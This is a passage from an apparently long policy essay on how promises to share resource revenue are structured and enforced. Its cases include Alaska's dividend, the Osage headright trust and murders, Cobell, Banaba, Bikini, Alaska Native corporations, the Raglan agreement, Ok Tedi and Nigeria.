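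Stapp defended the dividend as a limit on government, because legislators who want to spend more have to explain why a program is worth more than a dividend check. Senator Robert Myers added that in most oil states, private landowners receive royalties and spend them locally. In Alaska, the state owns most of the oil, and the dividend is the only part of the royalties that reaches households directly.

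These arguments are about whether Alaska should pay the formula amount, not whether it promised to. Lawmakers who think the formula is too generous can repeal it by a simple majority. Keeping the formula but paying only a quarter of the amount it sets lets them avoid a vote to lower the dividend permanently, and lets candidates keep promising the full amount without naming a tax to pay for it.

### Why the constitutional amendments failed

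Two recent proposals would have put the dividend in the constitution, but they would have protected it to very different degrees. House Joint Resolution 7 would have required the state to pay a dividend "according to a formula set out in law". Residents could then have sued for the formula amount, but a simple majority of legislators could have changed the formula first to lower it. The House voted 22–18 for the resolution in April 2024, five votes short of the two thirds it needed (Brooks, 2024, *Alaska House votes down constitutional guarantee for Permanent Fund dividend*).

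Opponents warned that the existing formula would create a deficit of more than $1.5 billion. Supporters answered that the Legislature could change the formula afterwards. But the lawmakers had a commitment problem of their own, because whichever side voted first would have nothing left to bargain with, and neither trusted the other to finish the deal. Many Democrats believed that Republicans would vote for the guarantee and then refuse to pass the taxes needed to fund it. During the debate, a motion to advance an income tax failed 20–20, and one to advance a sales tax failed 17–23. Representative Donna Mears then withdrew her support for the amendment.

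Dunleavy proposed a stronger guarantee in January 2026. The Alaska Legislature's *Senate Joint Resolution No. 23* (2026) would have merged the two accounts and limited withdrawals to 5% of the fund's average value. Half of each year's withdrawal would have gone to residents without an appropriation. Lawmakers could still have lowered the dividend by withdrawing less, but every dollar they kept from residents would have meant a dollar less from the fund for state services. They might have accepted that in a year of high oil prices, but in most years they need the money. The resolution was still in the Senate Finance Committee when the session ended in May.

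A narrower amendment, which would merge the accounts and add a withdrawal limit to the constitution, has come within one vote of reaching the ballot. The journalist Larry Persily told the Anchorage forum that even this amendment keeps failing because legislators who want a guaranteed dividend block any amendment without one, while those who oppose the guarantee block any amendment that includes it. Amendments need a two-thirds vote, so each group is large enough to stop the other.

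Kreiss-Tomkins plans to try again as governor. According to *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment* (Keithley, 2026), written by a supporter of the dividend, he would consider a constitutional guarantee as part of a compromise that also rewrites the formula and raises new revenue. In 2021, a bipartisan working group recommended giving residents half of the yearly withdrawal, which would have paid them about $3,080 each in 2026. This is less than the formula amount, but it would have cost the state about $1.3 billion more than the dividend it paid, and legislators would have had to agree on taxes or spending cuts to cover the difference.

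## Choosing who holds the money: royalties in trust for indigenous owners

Alaska's lawmakers could shrink the dividend partly because the money stayed in the state's accounts. A drafter can avoid this by sending the money to a trustee, who must use it for the beneficiaries, as the trustees of Hampton's fuel allotment have done for two centuries. Trusts have worked less well for indigenous owners of oil, phosphate and farmland. Their trustee has usually been a government, which often had its own interest in the resource and was difficult to sue.

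### What a trustee must do

Suppose the mining company sends the valley families' 5% to a trustee. The duty of loyalty forbids her to profit from the arrangement or to favor anyone over the families. If she also owns the smelter that buys the ore, she gains from a low ore price that cuts the families' share. English courts are therefore strict with trustees who buy trust property for themselves. A beneficiary can have the sale cancelled even if the price was fair, because nobody can know what price a trustee with no personal stake would have insisted on.

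The duty of prudence covers how she manages the money. Hewitt (2006) explains in *Osage Tribe of Indians of Oklahoma v. United States* that a prudent trustee looks into the available investments, chooses among them with reasonable skill and avoids putting the capital at risk. If she leaves $1 million in an account without interest for a year when safe deposits pay 4%, she costs the families $40,000, which a court can make her repay.

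The families cannot enforce either duty without accounts. According to *Cobell v. Salazar* (Sentelle, 2009), a trustee's report must let beneficiaries work out "whether the trust has been faithfully carried out". If records are missing, courts usually resolve doubts against the trustee, because a trustee would otherwise gain by losing records.

All of this assumes a court will hear the families' complaint. People generally cannot sue a government without its consent, and until 1946 most American tribes needed a special act of Congress to sue over old claims. Congress has since generally let Native people sue over mismanaged assets, according to Marketplace's *How government-mandated “guardianship” enabled the Osage murders* (2023).

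### Equal shares in Osage oil

The Osage had bought their reservation in what is now Oklahoma. In 1906 they divided the surface among themselves but kept the minerals in common. Smith (2025), in *Fletcher v. United States*, describes the trust that Congress created for the Osage. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received an equal share of the mineral income, called a headright. The tribe leases out the drilling rights, and the Interior Secretary must approve each lease. The federal government collects the royalties, invests them, subtracts state production taxes and the tribe's expenses, and distributes the rest every quarter.

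This rule left little to argue about, since nobody's income depended on whether there was oil under their own plot. It also made the Osage rich. A couple with three children received more than $65,000 in 1926, or about $13,000 per headright (roughly $240,000 in today's money), according to an account published by the American Oil & Gas Historical Society.

In 1921 Congress required Osage adults to show that they were competent to manage their money. Those who didn't were assigned guardians, and Richardson's *Terror on the Osage Reservation* describes how lawyers, bankers and businessmen used the position to steal from their wards. Some white men married into Osage families and became their own wives' guardians.

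Headrights also passed to heirs, so one person could collect several as relatives died. William Hale, a prominent rancher, plotted to gain headrights this way with his nephew Ernest Burkhart, whose wife Mollie was Osage. Burkhart applied to become Mollie's guardian in 1922. The FBI's *Murder and Mayhem in the Osage Hills* (2005) lists the deaths in her family. Her sister Anna Brown was found in a ravine in May 1921, shot in the head, and their mother died suspiciously two months later. In 1923 a bomb killed another sister and her husband.

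The FBI counts at least two dozen deaths in the area, while Richardson puts the number of killings at nearly 60. The federal government was slow to protect the people whose money it held. The Bureau of Investigation, the FBI's predecessor, acted only after the tribe formally asked it to and paid the Justice Department $20,000, Marketplace reports. Burkhart eventually confessed, and a jury convicted Hale.

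The government kept making the quarterly payments throughout, and the thefts happened after the money left the Treasury but before it reached the beneficiaries. Looking only at Treasury payments would therefore have made the promise appear to work. A drafter should ask who can receive money on a beneficiary's behalf and who gets the share when the beneficiary dies.

In 1925 Congress barred people who were not Osage from inheriting headrights from anyone of at least half Osage ancestry. Outsiders could still acquire headrights in other ways until Congress set strict limits in 1978, according to the appeals ruling *26 F.4th 1314*. By then many headrights had permanently left the tribe. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Non-Osage Headright Holders* (2022) lists an oil company, an animal charity, the Archbishop of New York and the University of Texas, whose regents held 2.75 headrights.

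### How the government managed the Osage fund

For most of the twentieth century, the Osage could not check what their trustee was doing. They did not receive an accounting that might have met the legal standard until December 31, 1995, which was 89 years after the trust began. The tribe sued in 1999 and 2000, and the court began by examining a sample of four leases and five months between 1976 and 1989.

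Even in that small sample, Hewitt found five breaches of duty. The government had failed to collect royalties on the highest price buyers offered, had collected too little while federal price controls were in force, had been slow to deposit money, had left too much of it in cash, and had earned too little on the rest. An expert for the government claimed to have traced particular royalty payments into particular investments. Under questioning, he could not explain how he knew which money had gone where, so the judge relied on the fund's overall results instead.

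The Osage Tribe won two judgments worth about $331 million for losses between 1972 and 2000. In 2011 the government agreed to pay $380 million, according to the Department of the Interior's *United States and Osage Tribe Announce $380 Million Settlement* (2011). The settlement was about $49 million more than the judgments, and it ended all the tribe's mismanagement claims up to September 2011, including those from before 1972. Headright owners received $345.8 million, or about $155,000 per headright, and lawyers received the rest. The government also promised regular statements, information from annual audits and a procedure for resolving disputes.

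Individual owners had to sue separately, starting in 2002, for the right to see the accounts. A trial court held that only the tribe could demand an accounting, but an appeals court disagreed in 2013. The government produced the accounts in October 2017, and four owners used them to sue over how it had managed the money. In August 2025 Judge Smith held that the 2011 settlement barred their older claims but let the later ones continue. A trust deed that gave every beneficiary the right to inspect the accounts and to sue could have saved them much of this time.

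The payments continue, and the Osage Nation lists $6,230 for September 2026, apparently the quarterly payment on one full headright. Four payments of that size would come to about $25,000 a year, roughly a tenth of the 1926 figure after inflation. The Osage were promised a share of the mineral income, which depends on the price of oil and on how much the wells still produce, so the lower payments don't in themselves show that the trustee is underpaying. More than 5,000 owners now divide the 2,229 headrights, so the average owner has less than half of one.

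### The missing records behind Cobell

The federal government also holds land and money for individual Native Americans. Starting in 1887, it divided many reservations into plots for individuals but kept legal title to them. It leases the plots for grazing, logging or drilling and credits the income to Individual Indian Money accounts. Each owner is entitled to the income from her share of the land.

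This rule became harder to apply with each generation, because heirs inherited shares of a whole plot, not separate pieces of it. The Interior Department estimated that 58,000 tracts had over 1.4 million separate interests, an average of about 24 per tract, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012). If 24 people own equal shares of a field that rents for $480 a year, each should receive $20, and keeping track of each share may cost more than that.

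Elouise Cobell, a banker who grew up on the Blackfeet Reservation in Montana, led a lawsuit in 1996 to make the government account for the trust money. Berger, in *Elouise Cobell*, quotes her complaint that the beneficiaries "can't fire" the people mismanaging it. In *Cobell v. Babbitt* (1999), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the government did not know how much money was in the trust or how much there should have been. The government could not give an accurate account to most of the more than 300,000 beneficiaries. The Treasury had allowed officials to destroy documents more than six years and seven months old.

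A private trustee who loses the records has to pay to reconstruct them, but here the trustee was the government, which could change the law. In 2003 a judge ordered a full historical accounting, which would have raised the cost from $335 million to more than $10 billion. Congress then suspended the duty to account until the end of 2004, and afterward limited the money available for the work. In 2008 another judge concluded that Congress would never fund a proper accounting and awarded the account holders $455.6 million. They had claimed $3.6 billion in missing payments, plus $43.4 billion for the benefit the government had gained from keeping the money.

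An appeals court reversed that decision in 2009. Judge Sentelle ordered the Interior Department to provide the best accounting it could with whatever Congress was willing to spend. This limit made practical sense because the accounts contained about 25 million transactions of less than $500, and checking one would have cost more on average than the transaction was worth. A complete history might have taken 200 years. But the ruling also let the government decide how much to spend on finding out what it owed.

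The two sides settled that December for $3.4 billion. Sentelle had warned that without an accounting, beneficiaries could hope only for a check "in an arbitrary amount", and part of the settlement fit that description. Each member of the class that had sought an accounting got $1,000, regardless of how much of their money the government had lost. Members of a second group received payments for mismanagement, based partly on the income in their accounts.

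Of the $3.4 billion, $2 billion was for buying small shares of land. The Department of the Interior's *Three Million Acres of Land Returned to Tribes* (2023) reports that the program paid $1.69 billion to more than 123,000 people, about $13,700 each, and returned nearly 3 million acres to tribes. The purchases dealt with one cause of the accounting problem, the splitting of land into small shares, which a drafter could avoid by limiting how far heirs can divide a share. Keeping a second copy of the records with someone other than the trustee would also have helped, at comparatively little cost.

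### Banaba's unenforceable trust

On Banaba, a small coral island in the central Pacific, officials described the islanders' royalties as a trust, but an English court refused to enforce it. In 1900 a British company obtained the right to mine the island's phosphate for 999 years at £50 a year. A 1913 agreement added a royalty of sixpence a ton for a Banaban fund. In 1920 the governments of Britain, Australia and New Zealand bought the business and supplied the phosphate to farmers as fertilizer at roughly what it cost to produce.

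Britain therefore had a conflict of interest, because its officials on the island set or negotiated the royalties and held them for the Banabans, while its partners wanted cheap fertilizer. Suppose a ton was worth 30 shillings on the open market and farmers paid 20. A trustee who answered only to the islanders would have tried to get them part of the 10-shilling difference. When the Banabans refused to give up more land on the terms offered, the colonial government took it without their consent in 1931.

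Japan occupied Banaba in 1942, deported most of the islanders and killed nearly all of those it kept there. After the war, British officials took about 1,000 survivors from camps to Rabi, an island in Fiji about 2,000 kilometers from Banaba. The colonial government had bought Rabi with the Banabans' royalties. Mining resumed without them and lasted until 1979. By the 1960s, the colony that governed Banaba received about 85% of the phosphate revenue paid locally, and the Banabans about 15%.

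The Banabans sued in London, and the judge, Robert Megarry, heard the case for more than 200 days and visited both islands. In *Tito v Waddell (No 2)*, reported in 1977, he distinguished a trust in the lower sense, which is a legal obligation that courts enforce, from a trust in the higher sense, which is a duty of government for which ministers answer politically. He decided that the Crown owed the Banabans only the higher kind of duty, so they could not use the rules against self-dealing by trustees. They won a claim that the mining body had broken its contracts by not replanting the land, but the damages were small.

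The three governments then offered A$10 million without admitting that they owed anything, and the Banabans accepted in 1981.

The Osage trust also depended on officials who had other loyalties, but American courts enforced it. The 1906 act required the government to hold "all moneys due" in trust and specified who should be paid and when. Congress had also consented to such lawsuits against the government before the Osage sued. An agreement should therefore state that the trustee's duties are legally enforceable, rather than rely on the word "trust" alone, and name the court. It should also bar anyone who buys the resource from serving as trustee.

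### Bikini after 2017

The United States moved 167 people off Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands in 1946 and exploded 23 nuclear devices there over the next twelve years. Some families returned around 1970, but the government removed them again in 1978 because their food was radioactive. Congress later put about $110 million into a fund to clean up and resettle the atoll. The islanders' local council proposed how to spend the money, and the Interior Department could reject the council's budget.

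In 2017 the council asked for full control. The department agreed that November because it believed the islanders should make their own decisions. The fund then held about $59 million, and by early 2023 only about $100,000 was left. The council had spent about $11 million a year, not counting investment income, on things such as land in Hawaii, ships and aircraft. Regular payments to the islanders stopped.

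The request for control was reasonable. Many islanders lived on Kili, which has no lagoon and where boats often cannot land, so a ship or a plane was not obviously a luxury. The fund had also shrunk under American oversight, because it paid for housing, food and services as well as cleanup work. Ending the oversight removed the only outsider who could have stopped the spending, though it does not by itself explain why nearly all of the money went so quickly.

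A limit on withdrawals would have slowed the losses without giving the department a say in what the council bought. If the council could have withdrawn at most 5% of the balance each year, the fund would still have held about $46 million after five years, even with no earnings. Such a limit would have been hardest on older islanders, who might have waited the rest of their lives for projects that the fund could have paid for immediately. The council could have kept some flexibility by asking the islanders to vote on any larger withdrawal.

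### Self-government and outside checks

The Banabans lost most of their money before it reached their fund, because the people setting the royalty also wanted cheap phosphate. Auditors could have accounted for all the money in the fund without noticing the loss. To detect this kind of loss, beneficiaries need to know the market price and have their own adviser when the parties set the terms. The Bikini losses happened after the money arrived and would have shown up in any bank statement, but nobody outside the council had the power to act on them.

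One argument for giving beneficiaries control is the record of bad trustees. Another is that beneficiaries bear the losses and know what they need, while a distant agency has little reason to work hard for them. Krepps and Caves tested part of this second argument in *Bureaucrats and Indians* (1994), a study of 75 tribes with forests. They found that when tribes took over forestry jobs from the Bureau of Indian Affairs, their forests produced more and their timber sold for higher prices. Tribes that took over these jobs may already have been better organized, so the change in control may not explain all of the improvement.

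Parker and Crepelle, in *A century after the Osage murders, ‘guardians’ still harm American Indians*, argue that federal oversight itself keeps people poor, because owners can make little use of heavily regulated property. This is a serious objection to requiring approval for every lease or sale, but a weaker one to an audit or a yearly limit on withdrawals, since neither requires an official to decide what the owners should do with their land.

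A council may also make choices that the people it represents would not. Bikini's voters could have replaced their council at the next election, but an election every four years is a weak defense for a fund that can be emptied in five. The Interior Department's record also depended on its role. It mismanaged the Osage and individual accounts when it collected the money, held it and reported on itself. At Bikini it had a veto over spending and little to gain from the fund, and most of the money was still there when its oversight ended.

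### How Alaska Native corporations share resource income

When Congress settled Alaska Native land claims in 1971, it gave about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to corporations owned by Alaska Natives instead of relying on a federal trustee. Twelve regional corporations received land, but some regions had much more oil, timber or ore than others. Section 7(i) of the settlement act therefore requires each corporation to share 70% of its revenue from timber and minerals among all twelve, in proportion to the number of Natives enrolled in each region.

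If a corporation with 10% of the enrollment earns $100 million from a mine, it keeps $30 million and puts $70 million into the pool. It gets back $7 million, so it ends up with $37 million. Another corporation of the same size with no mine gets $7 million. Each must then pass on at least half of what it receives from the pool to village corporations and to shareholders who do not belong to one.

The act did not define "revenue" precisely, and the corporations spent about a decade in court over it. An appeals court had to decide whether gravel counted among the minerals, and ruled in *Chugach Natives v. Doyon* (1978) that it did. Deductions mattered more. If the corporation with the mine can deduct $20 million of office costs that it would have paid anyway, only $80 million is left to share. That corporation then has $49.6 million before paying for its offices, up from $37 million, and the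 other eleven together receive $12.6 million less.

In 1982 all twelve corporations signed an agreement that set common accounting rules and sent later disputes to arbitration. They have continued to share revenue since then. NANA, the corporation for northwest Alaska, owns the land under the Red Dog zinc mine and has passed more than $1 billion to the others. Unlike the holder of a single headright or a $20 share of rent, every corporation that depends on NANA's figures has its own accountants and lawyers and a financial reason to check them.

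The arrangement works less well for a region with a mine, which keeps only part of the income but bears nearly all of the local damage. Native shareholders also suffered from bad investments, even though they ran their own corporations. The Bering Straits corporation filed for bankruptcy in 1986, and the Chugach corporation in 1991. But the sharing rule did not depend on any one board's judgment, and the struggling corporations could still count on income from the others' resources.

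Congress also kept outsiders from buying the shares, and non-Natives who inherit them cannot vote. But it gave no shares to Natives born after December 18, 1971, most of whom could get them only by gift or inheritance. Shareholders of several corporations have since voted to issue new shares to their children and grandchildren, although this reduced their own dividends.

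## When a company makes the promise: mining agreements and donated shares

NANA shares in the income from Red Dog because it owns the ground under the mine. Most indigenous communities near a mine own neither the minerals nor the company that digs them. They can still offer their support, and mining companies in Canada and Australia now often pay for it through a contract called an impact and benefit agreement. The company promises money, jobs, work for local businesses and a say in environmental management, in exchange for what is in effect a promise not to fight the mine.

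Gunton (2024), in *Community benefit agreements and impact assessment*, describes these contracts as legally binding but separate from government regulation. If the company stops paying, the community can sue for breach of contract without having to prove that anyone held money in trust. Gunton also estimated what one such agreement costs Baffinland, which runs the Mary River iron mine in Arctic Canada. The cost was low compared with both the mine's total cash costs and what a conflict with the Inuit might cost. That gives the company a good reason to keep paying, though it may mean the Inuit could have asked for more.

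Researchers disagree about whether these agreements are good for communities. In Gunton's review, some credit them with bringing development to remote communities and giving them more control. Others argue that the agreements legitimize a system in which companies still hold most of the power, and that they let governments avoid their responsibility to provide services. The Fort Berthold tribes similarly complained about using their compensation to pay for what the government should have funded.

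### One mine, four ways to pay

Suppose a mine sells 1 million tonnes of ore a year at $100 a tonne and spends $70 a tonne to produce it. It must repay its lenders $10 million a year before it pays out the rest as dividends. The nearby community can choose to receive $3 a tonne, 3% of revenue, 10% of profit, or 15% of the shares. Each option brings in $3 million in a normal year, but the amounts differ widely when conditions change.

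| Year | Revenue | Profit | $3 a tonne | 3% of revenue | 10% of profit | 15% of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 30 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Price rises to $150 | 150 | 80 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Price falls to $60 | 60 | −10 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Costs rise to $90 | 100 | 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Output doubles | 200 | 60 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

Over the first three years in the table, the shares pay $13.5 million and the tonnage payment $9 million. The community earns the extra money by taking on risk that the company would otherwise bear. When the price falls to $60, the mine loses $10 million, and the tonnage payment raises its loss to $13 million.

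The choice also affects how the company might avoid paying. A tonnage payment is due even when the company is short of cash, so a bad year gives it a strong reason to default. Under a profit share, the company owes nothing in such a year, but it can reduce the payment, and therefore the dividend, by paying its parent firm a management fee.

Another weakness of shares is that the board can keep profits in the company. The *IBA Community Toolkit* (Gibson and O'Faircheallaigh 2026), a guide for indigenous negotiators, describes a 2023 agreement in northern Australia that dealt with this. The community appoints only one of five directors, but decisions on dividend policy, new loans and dealings with the parent company require a unanimous board.

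Many communities combine several kinds of payment. Gunton, Markey and Gunton (2024), in *Best Practice Guidelines for Negotiating Impact Benefit Agreements to Achieve Just Outcomes*, modeled seven schemes for one metal mine. Fixed payments were worth C$36 million in present value whatever the metal price. A profit royalty was worth C$8 million at low prices and C$41 million at high ones, and a joint venture ranged from a loss of C$4 million to a gain of C$49 million. Combining fixed payments with royalties on revenue and profit was worth between C$63 million and C$100 million. That scheme was worth the most largely because it added three payments together, and a community can get all three only if it persuades the company to pay more overall. A fairer argument for combining payments is that the fixed part provides a minimum income while the rest can grow.

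The percentage matters as much as the base it applies to. Gibson and O’Faircheallaigh report that revenue royalties in Canadian agreements typically run from 1.5% to 5%, and profit royalties from 3% to 5%. At the invented mine, 4% of profit equals only 1.2% of revenue in a normal year. Unless other payments make up the difference, communities that accept a profit royalty at these rates take on more risk and receive less money than they would with a revenue royalty.

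A community can also ask for a larger share when prices rise. A formula from a negotiation in Queensland multiplies the royalty rate by the current price divided by an agreed base price. With a base rate of 3% and a base price of $100, the mine would owe 4.5% when the price reached $150. It would pay $6.75 million that year instead of the $4.5 million due at the base rate.

### Raglan's good and bad years

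The Raglan nickel mine is in Nunavik, the Inuit region of northern Quebec. In 1995 its owner, a subsidiary of the mining company Falconbridge, signed an agreement with the villages of Salluit and Kangiqsujuaq, their landholding corporations, and Makivik, the corporation that represents Nunavik's Inuit. A draft of *The Raglan Agreement* (1995), dated shortly before the signing, combines modest guaranteed payments with a profit share. The company was to pay C$1 million when it decided to build the mine and another C$1 million when production began. Guaranteed yearly payments would then rise in steps from C$575,000 to C$1,075,000.

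The profit share is 4.5% of the mine's operating cash flow, or revenue minus a long list of costs. The company could first recover the cost of building the mine and carry losses forward from month to month. Production began in late 1997, but the recorded payments only became large almost a decade later.

| Year of payment | Amount (C$ million) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 9.3 | Natural Resources Canada's *Raglan Mine* |
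| 2007 | 16.7 | Natural Resources Canada |
| 2008 | 32.4 | George, in *Payout hit by plummeting commodity; price* |
| 2009 | 6.8 | George |
| 2010 | 7.7 | Xstrata Nickel (2010) |
| 2011 | 15.2 | Makivvik (2011) |

The payments from 2006 to 2009 add up to C$65.2 million, and George put the total since the agreement began at just over C$65.4 million. The next year, Xstrata Nickel, which then owned the mine, gave a running total that would allow for about C$8 million in payments before 2006. By either figure, the Inuit received very little profit share in the mine's first eight years.

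Payments then fell by 79% in one year when the price of nickel collapsed. If the payments consisted only of the profit share, the mine's operating cash flow must have dropped from about C$720 million to C$151 million. The guaranteed money, around C$1 million a year, was too little to make up for the communities' loss. The formula required the smaller payment, so it did not breach the agreement.

The draft closes some of the loopholes in profit sharing. It values the nickel at the average price that the whole Falconbridge group received from customers, so the company could not cut the share by selling cheaply to its own refinery. The company also could not deduct interest on loans, but it could charge the mine for head-office staff at their hourly cost plus 60%, so it would bill C$80 an hour for an employee who cost C$90,000 a year. Makivik receives a certified statement each year and can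 ask the company's auditors to confirm it, but has to pay for their opinion.

Most of the money went to the people living nearest the mine. Of the 2008 payment, C$23 million went to Salluit and Kangiqsujuaq, according to Nunatsiaq News' *It's like winning the lottery*. Salluit divided its C$14 million among about 1,100 people, giving each adult C$15,000 and each child C$3,500. Some bought hunting and fishing equipment or paid off debts. The article also describes more drug dealing, more injuries and a labor shortage as people took the summer off. Kangiqsujuaq paid its roughly 520 beneficiaries C$4,000 each, or about C$2.1 million of its C$9 million share, so the village apparently kept most of the money for other uses.

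Glencore's *Raglan Mine* puts the total distributed from 1995 to 2023 at more than C$220 million. Ten years into the agreement, Nunatsiaq News' *Raglan Mine figures continue to disappoint* described it as worth at least C$75 million over 20 years. Xstrata took over Falconbridge in 2006 and Glencore took over Xstrata in 2013, and both new owners kept paying although their managers had not made the promise.

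They still needed the Inuit, because the mine ships its nickel through a port at Deception Bay, where Inuit hunt, and keeps opening new deposits as old ones run out. The draft has separate rules for new projects, with binding arbitration for some disputes. A committee with equal numbers of Inuit and company representatives meets several times a year, so both sides can raise problems early. Raglan Mine's *2025 Engagement Report* calls the agreement "key to our social license to operate". Raglan does depend on the region, although a company would say this in any case.

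The agreement did less well on jobs, which many Inuit had considered its main benefit. After ten years, 82 of the mine's 527 employees were Inuit, or 15.5%, compared with the 20% the parties had hoped for. A company can share profits by writing a check, but hiring depends on schooling, training and whether people want to spend weeks at a remote mine. A drafter who cares about jobs should include a penalty for missing the target, such as a larger contribution to training.

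### Bargaining power in Australia

Raglan is well known partly because it paid so much, so it is a poor guide to what a typical community can expect. *Negotiations in the Indigenous World* (2016), by O'Faircheallaigh, a political scientist who has worked with indigenous organizations for decades, compares 45 negotiations between Aboriginal peoples and mining companies across Australia's main mining regions. It also studies four negotiations in Australia and Canada more closely.

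O'Faircheallaigh used separate criteria for different parts of an agreement. Comparing payments alone would have been misleading, because some communities accept less money in exchange for more control over the mine. On environmental protection, the scale runs from −1 to 6. An agreement scores −1 if it takes away rights that the community already had, because it can then be worse than no agreement, which a comparison of payments would miss. It scores 0 if it has no provisions on the subject, 2 if it promises to consult the community, 5 if it requires joint decisions, and 6 if it gives the community the power to act alone against environmental damage.

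The agreements varied widely, and O'Faircheallaigh's main explanation is bargaining power. *Negotiations between mining companies and Aboriginal communities*, an earlier paper by O'Faircheallaigh, identifies land ownership as one source of that power. The law also affects how much bargaining power a community has. Traditional owners of Aboriginal land in the Northern Territory can generally refuse to let a company explore there. Under Australia's native title law, by contrast, a company that cannot reach an agreement can go to a tribunal. Between 1996 and 2006 the tribunal ruled on 17 mining leases in such disputes. It allowed all 17 and attached conditions, most of them procedural, to only seven.

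A community that expects to lose at the tribunal has little reason to hold out for better terms. Shingwaukonse faced much the same choice in 1850, between accepting the terms offered and holding out for better ones.

Secrecy weakens communities further, because many agreements are confidential. A community often can't find out what its neighbors received, while a large mining company knows the terms of every deal it has made. Gunton and colleagues compared the few agreements with known terms by dividing the present value of the payments by the project's capital cost. The result was 12.4% for Raglan and 3.8% for the Coastal GasLink pipeline in British Columbia. The comparison is rough because mines and pipelines earn different profits, but a negotiator who has seen both figures can at least ask why an offer is near the bottom of the range.

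A weaker community that copied Raglan's profit clause might therefore get a lower percentage and have more trouble collecting it. It could do better by gaining leverage first, for instance by negotiating jointly with neighboring communities or asking for a large payment before construction. At Mary River, the Inuit were to receive C$5 million on signing, C$5 million when the mine got its water license and C$10 million when the company decided to build. They could keep these advances if the agreement ended, but the company could deduct them from later royalties.

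### How BHP gave away its stake in Ok Tedi

Raglan's owners kept the mine and promised to share its profits. BHP, an Australian mining company, instead gave away its entire stake in a mine in Papua New Guinea. That gift is an early parallel to OpenAI's proposed share donation.

The Ok Tedi copper and gold mine opened in 1984 in the mountains of Western Province. A landslide had destroyed the foundations of the dam meant to hold its waste, and the government let the mine operate without one. The mine released tens of millions of tonnes of rock and ground ore a year into the Ok Tedi and Fly rivers. The waste raised the riverbeds, flooded gardens, killed forest and reduced the number of fish, harming some 50,000 people downstream. Landowners sued BHP in Melbourne and reached a settlement in 1996, but the dumping continued. In 1999 BHP acknowledged that the damage would be greater than it had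 predicted and began looking for a way to leave the project.

Closing the mine would have stopped the dumping, but the national government relied on its taxes and exports, and many villagers wanted the jobs and services it paid for. BHP wanted to leave without facing decades of lawsuits. In February 2002 it transferred its 52% stake to PNG Sustainable Development Program, a nonprofit company registered in Singapore a few months earlier. In return, Papua New Guinea passed a law protecting BHP from further claims over the pollution.

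The new company was to save two thirds of its income for the years after the mine closed and spend the rest on development projects. A third of the spending was for Western Province and two thirds for the rest of the country. Of every $90 in dividends, $60 went into savings, $20 to projects in other provinces and $10 to projects in Western Province. Not all of that $10 was for people who lived along the polluted rivers.

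The downstream villages also signed agreements with the mine itself, accepting its continued operation in exchange for compensation. After a 2007 review, the package was worth about 1.1 billion kina (over US$300 million) over what the parties then expected to be the mine's remaining life. These agreements gave the villagers a direct claim on the mine's payments, while their interest in BHP's gift was only indirect.

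Although BHP gave up its profits, it appointed three of the fund's seven directors, and Papua New Guinean institutions appointed another three. BHP argued that this protected the money from political interference. Critics objected that the company that had polluted the rivers was still helping to decide how to spend the proceeds.

### What the state took in 2013

By 2013 the fund owned about 63% of the mine, because another shareholder had left. Prime Minister Peter O'Neill wanted the state to control both the mine and the fund. That September, Parliament cancelled the fund's shares without paying the fund for them, issued new ones to the state and repealed BHP's legal protection. The fund sought international arbitration, but in 2015 the tribunal ruled that it had no power to hear the case.

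The fund's savings were in Singapore, where Papua New Guinea's Parliament had no power over them. Business Advantage PNG's *Papua New Guinea state loses US$1.4 billion PNGSDP legal battle* values them at US$1.4 billion. The state had to win in court to get control of them, so it sued in Singapore in 2014. It argued that an agreement with the fund and a charitable trust gave it the right to intervene. It also asked for access to the fund's books, according to the Singapore High Court's *Independent State of Papua New Guinea v PNG Sustainable Development Program Ltd* (2016).

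Justice Vinodh Coomaraswamy ruled against the state in the Singapore High Court's *Independent State of Papua New Guinea v PNG Sustainable Development Program Ltd* (2019), after weeks of hearings in 2018. The National reported in *State, PNGSDP dispute is about corporate governance* that he found the state's account "compelling" but said that it stood alone and that the state had not proved that a charitable trust existed. The state lost its appeal in the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment of the same name (2020). According to Dentons Rodyk (2020), the fund's own law firm, the judges agreed that the parties' written agreements were "a finely calibrated arrangement".

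Location mostly explains which assets survived. The mine cannot move, and the company that runs it exists under Papua New Guinean law, so Parliament could take the shares by majority vote. Vernon's obsolescing bargain describes this seizure well. The savings were already abroad, and a Singaporean court would not give the state control of them without proof of a legal right.

The Banaba islanders lost their case because there was no enforceable trust. The lack of one at Ok Tedi protected the money from the government, but it probably left the villagers with little to enforce either. A drafter can avoid this problem by giving beneficiaries enforceable rights and stating that the government has no power over the money.

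### The government's case

O'Neill's government had reasonable complaints. The majority owner of Papua New Guinea's largest mine was registered abroad and answered to no voters, and BHP had chosen part of its board. Taxpayers had also given BHP legal protection without knowing how much damage would follow. After more than a decade, the fund had earned billions of dollars from a mine that had polluted Western Province's rivers, yet many people there still lacked decent clinics, schools and roads.

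The argument about BHP's control was weaker by the time Parliament acted, because BHP had agreed in 2012 to give up its role in appointing directors. The government could have negotiated a larger share for Western Province or a board chosen partly by the villages, or it could have bought the shares. Instead it took them without compensation, which showed future donors and investors that a later Parliament could cancel such an arrangement.

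The state later transferred a third of the mine's shares to landowners and the provincial government. This gave the people around the mine and along the rivers a more direct stake than BHP's gift had, but the same Parliament could take it away. Loop PNG reported that, after the appeal failed, officials still cited the judges' sympathy for the state's position.

The fund cut back its work in Western Province during the dispute, and both sides paid lawyers for more than six years. In The National's *Court dismisses Govt's appeal*, the fund said the money would have been much better spent on development. The savings were safe in Singapore, but for much of that time they did little for the villages along the Fly.

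## Binding the government that collects: oil and mineral revenue shares

Papua New Guinea's Parliament had to pass a law to take the Ok Tedi shares. A government that promises a region a share of oil or mining revenue can break the promise more quietly, because it collects the money, keeps the accounts and writes the budget. Nigeria relied on its constitution to protect such a promise, Chad on a foreign lender, Indonesia on a peace agreement and Mongolia on its voters.

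### Nigeria's share for oil-producing regions

When Nigeria became independent in 1960, its constitution gave each region half of the royalties and rents from minerals found there. Export crops mattered far more than oil at the time, and each of the three regions had a major one: groundnuts in the north, cocoa in the west and palm oil in the east. Politicians in every region could therefore support the principle of derivation, which means returning revenue to the place that produced it.

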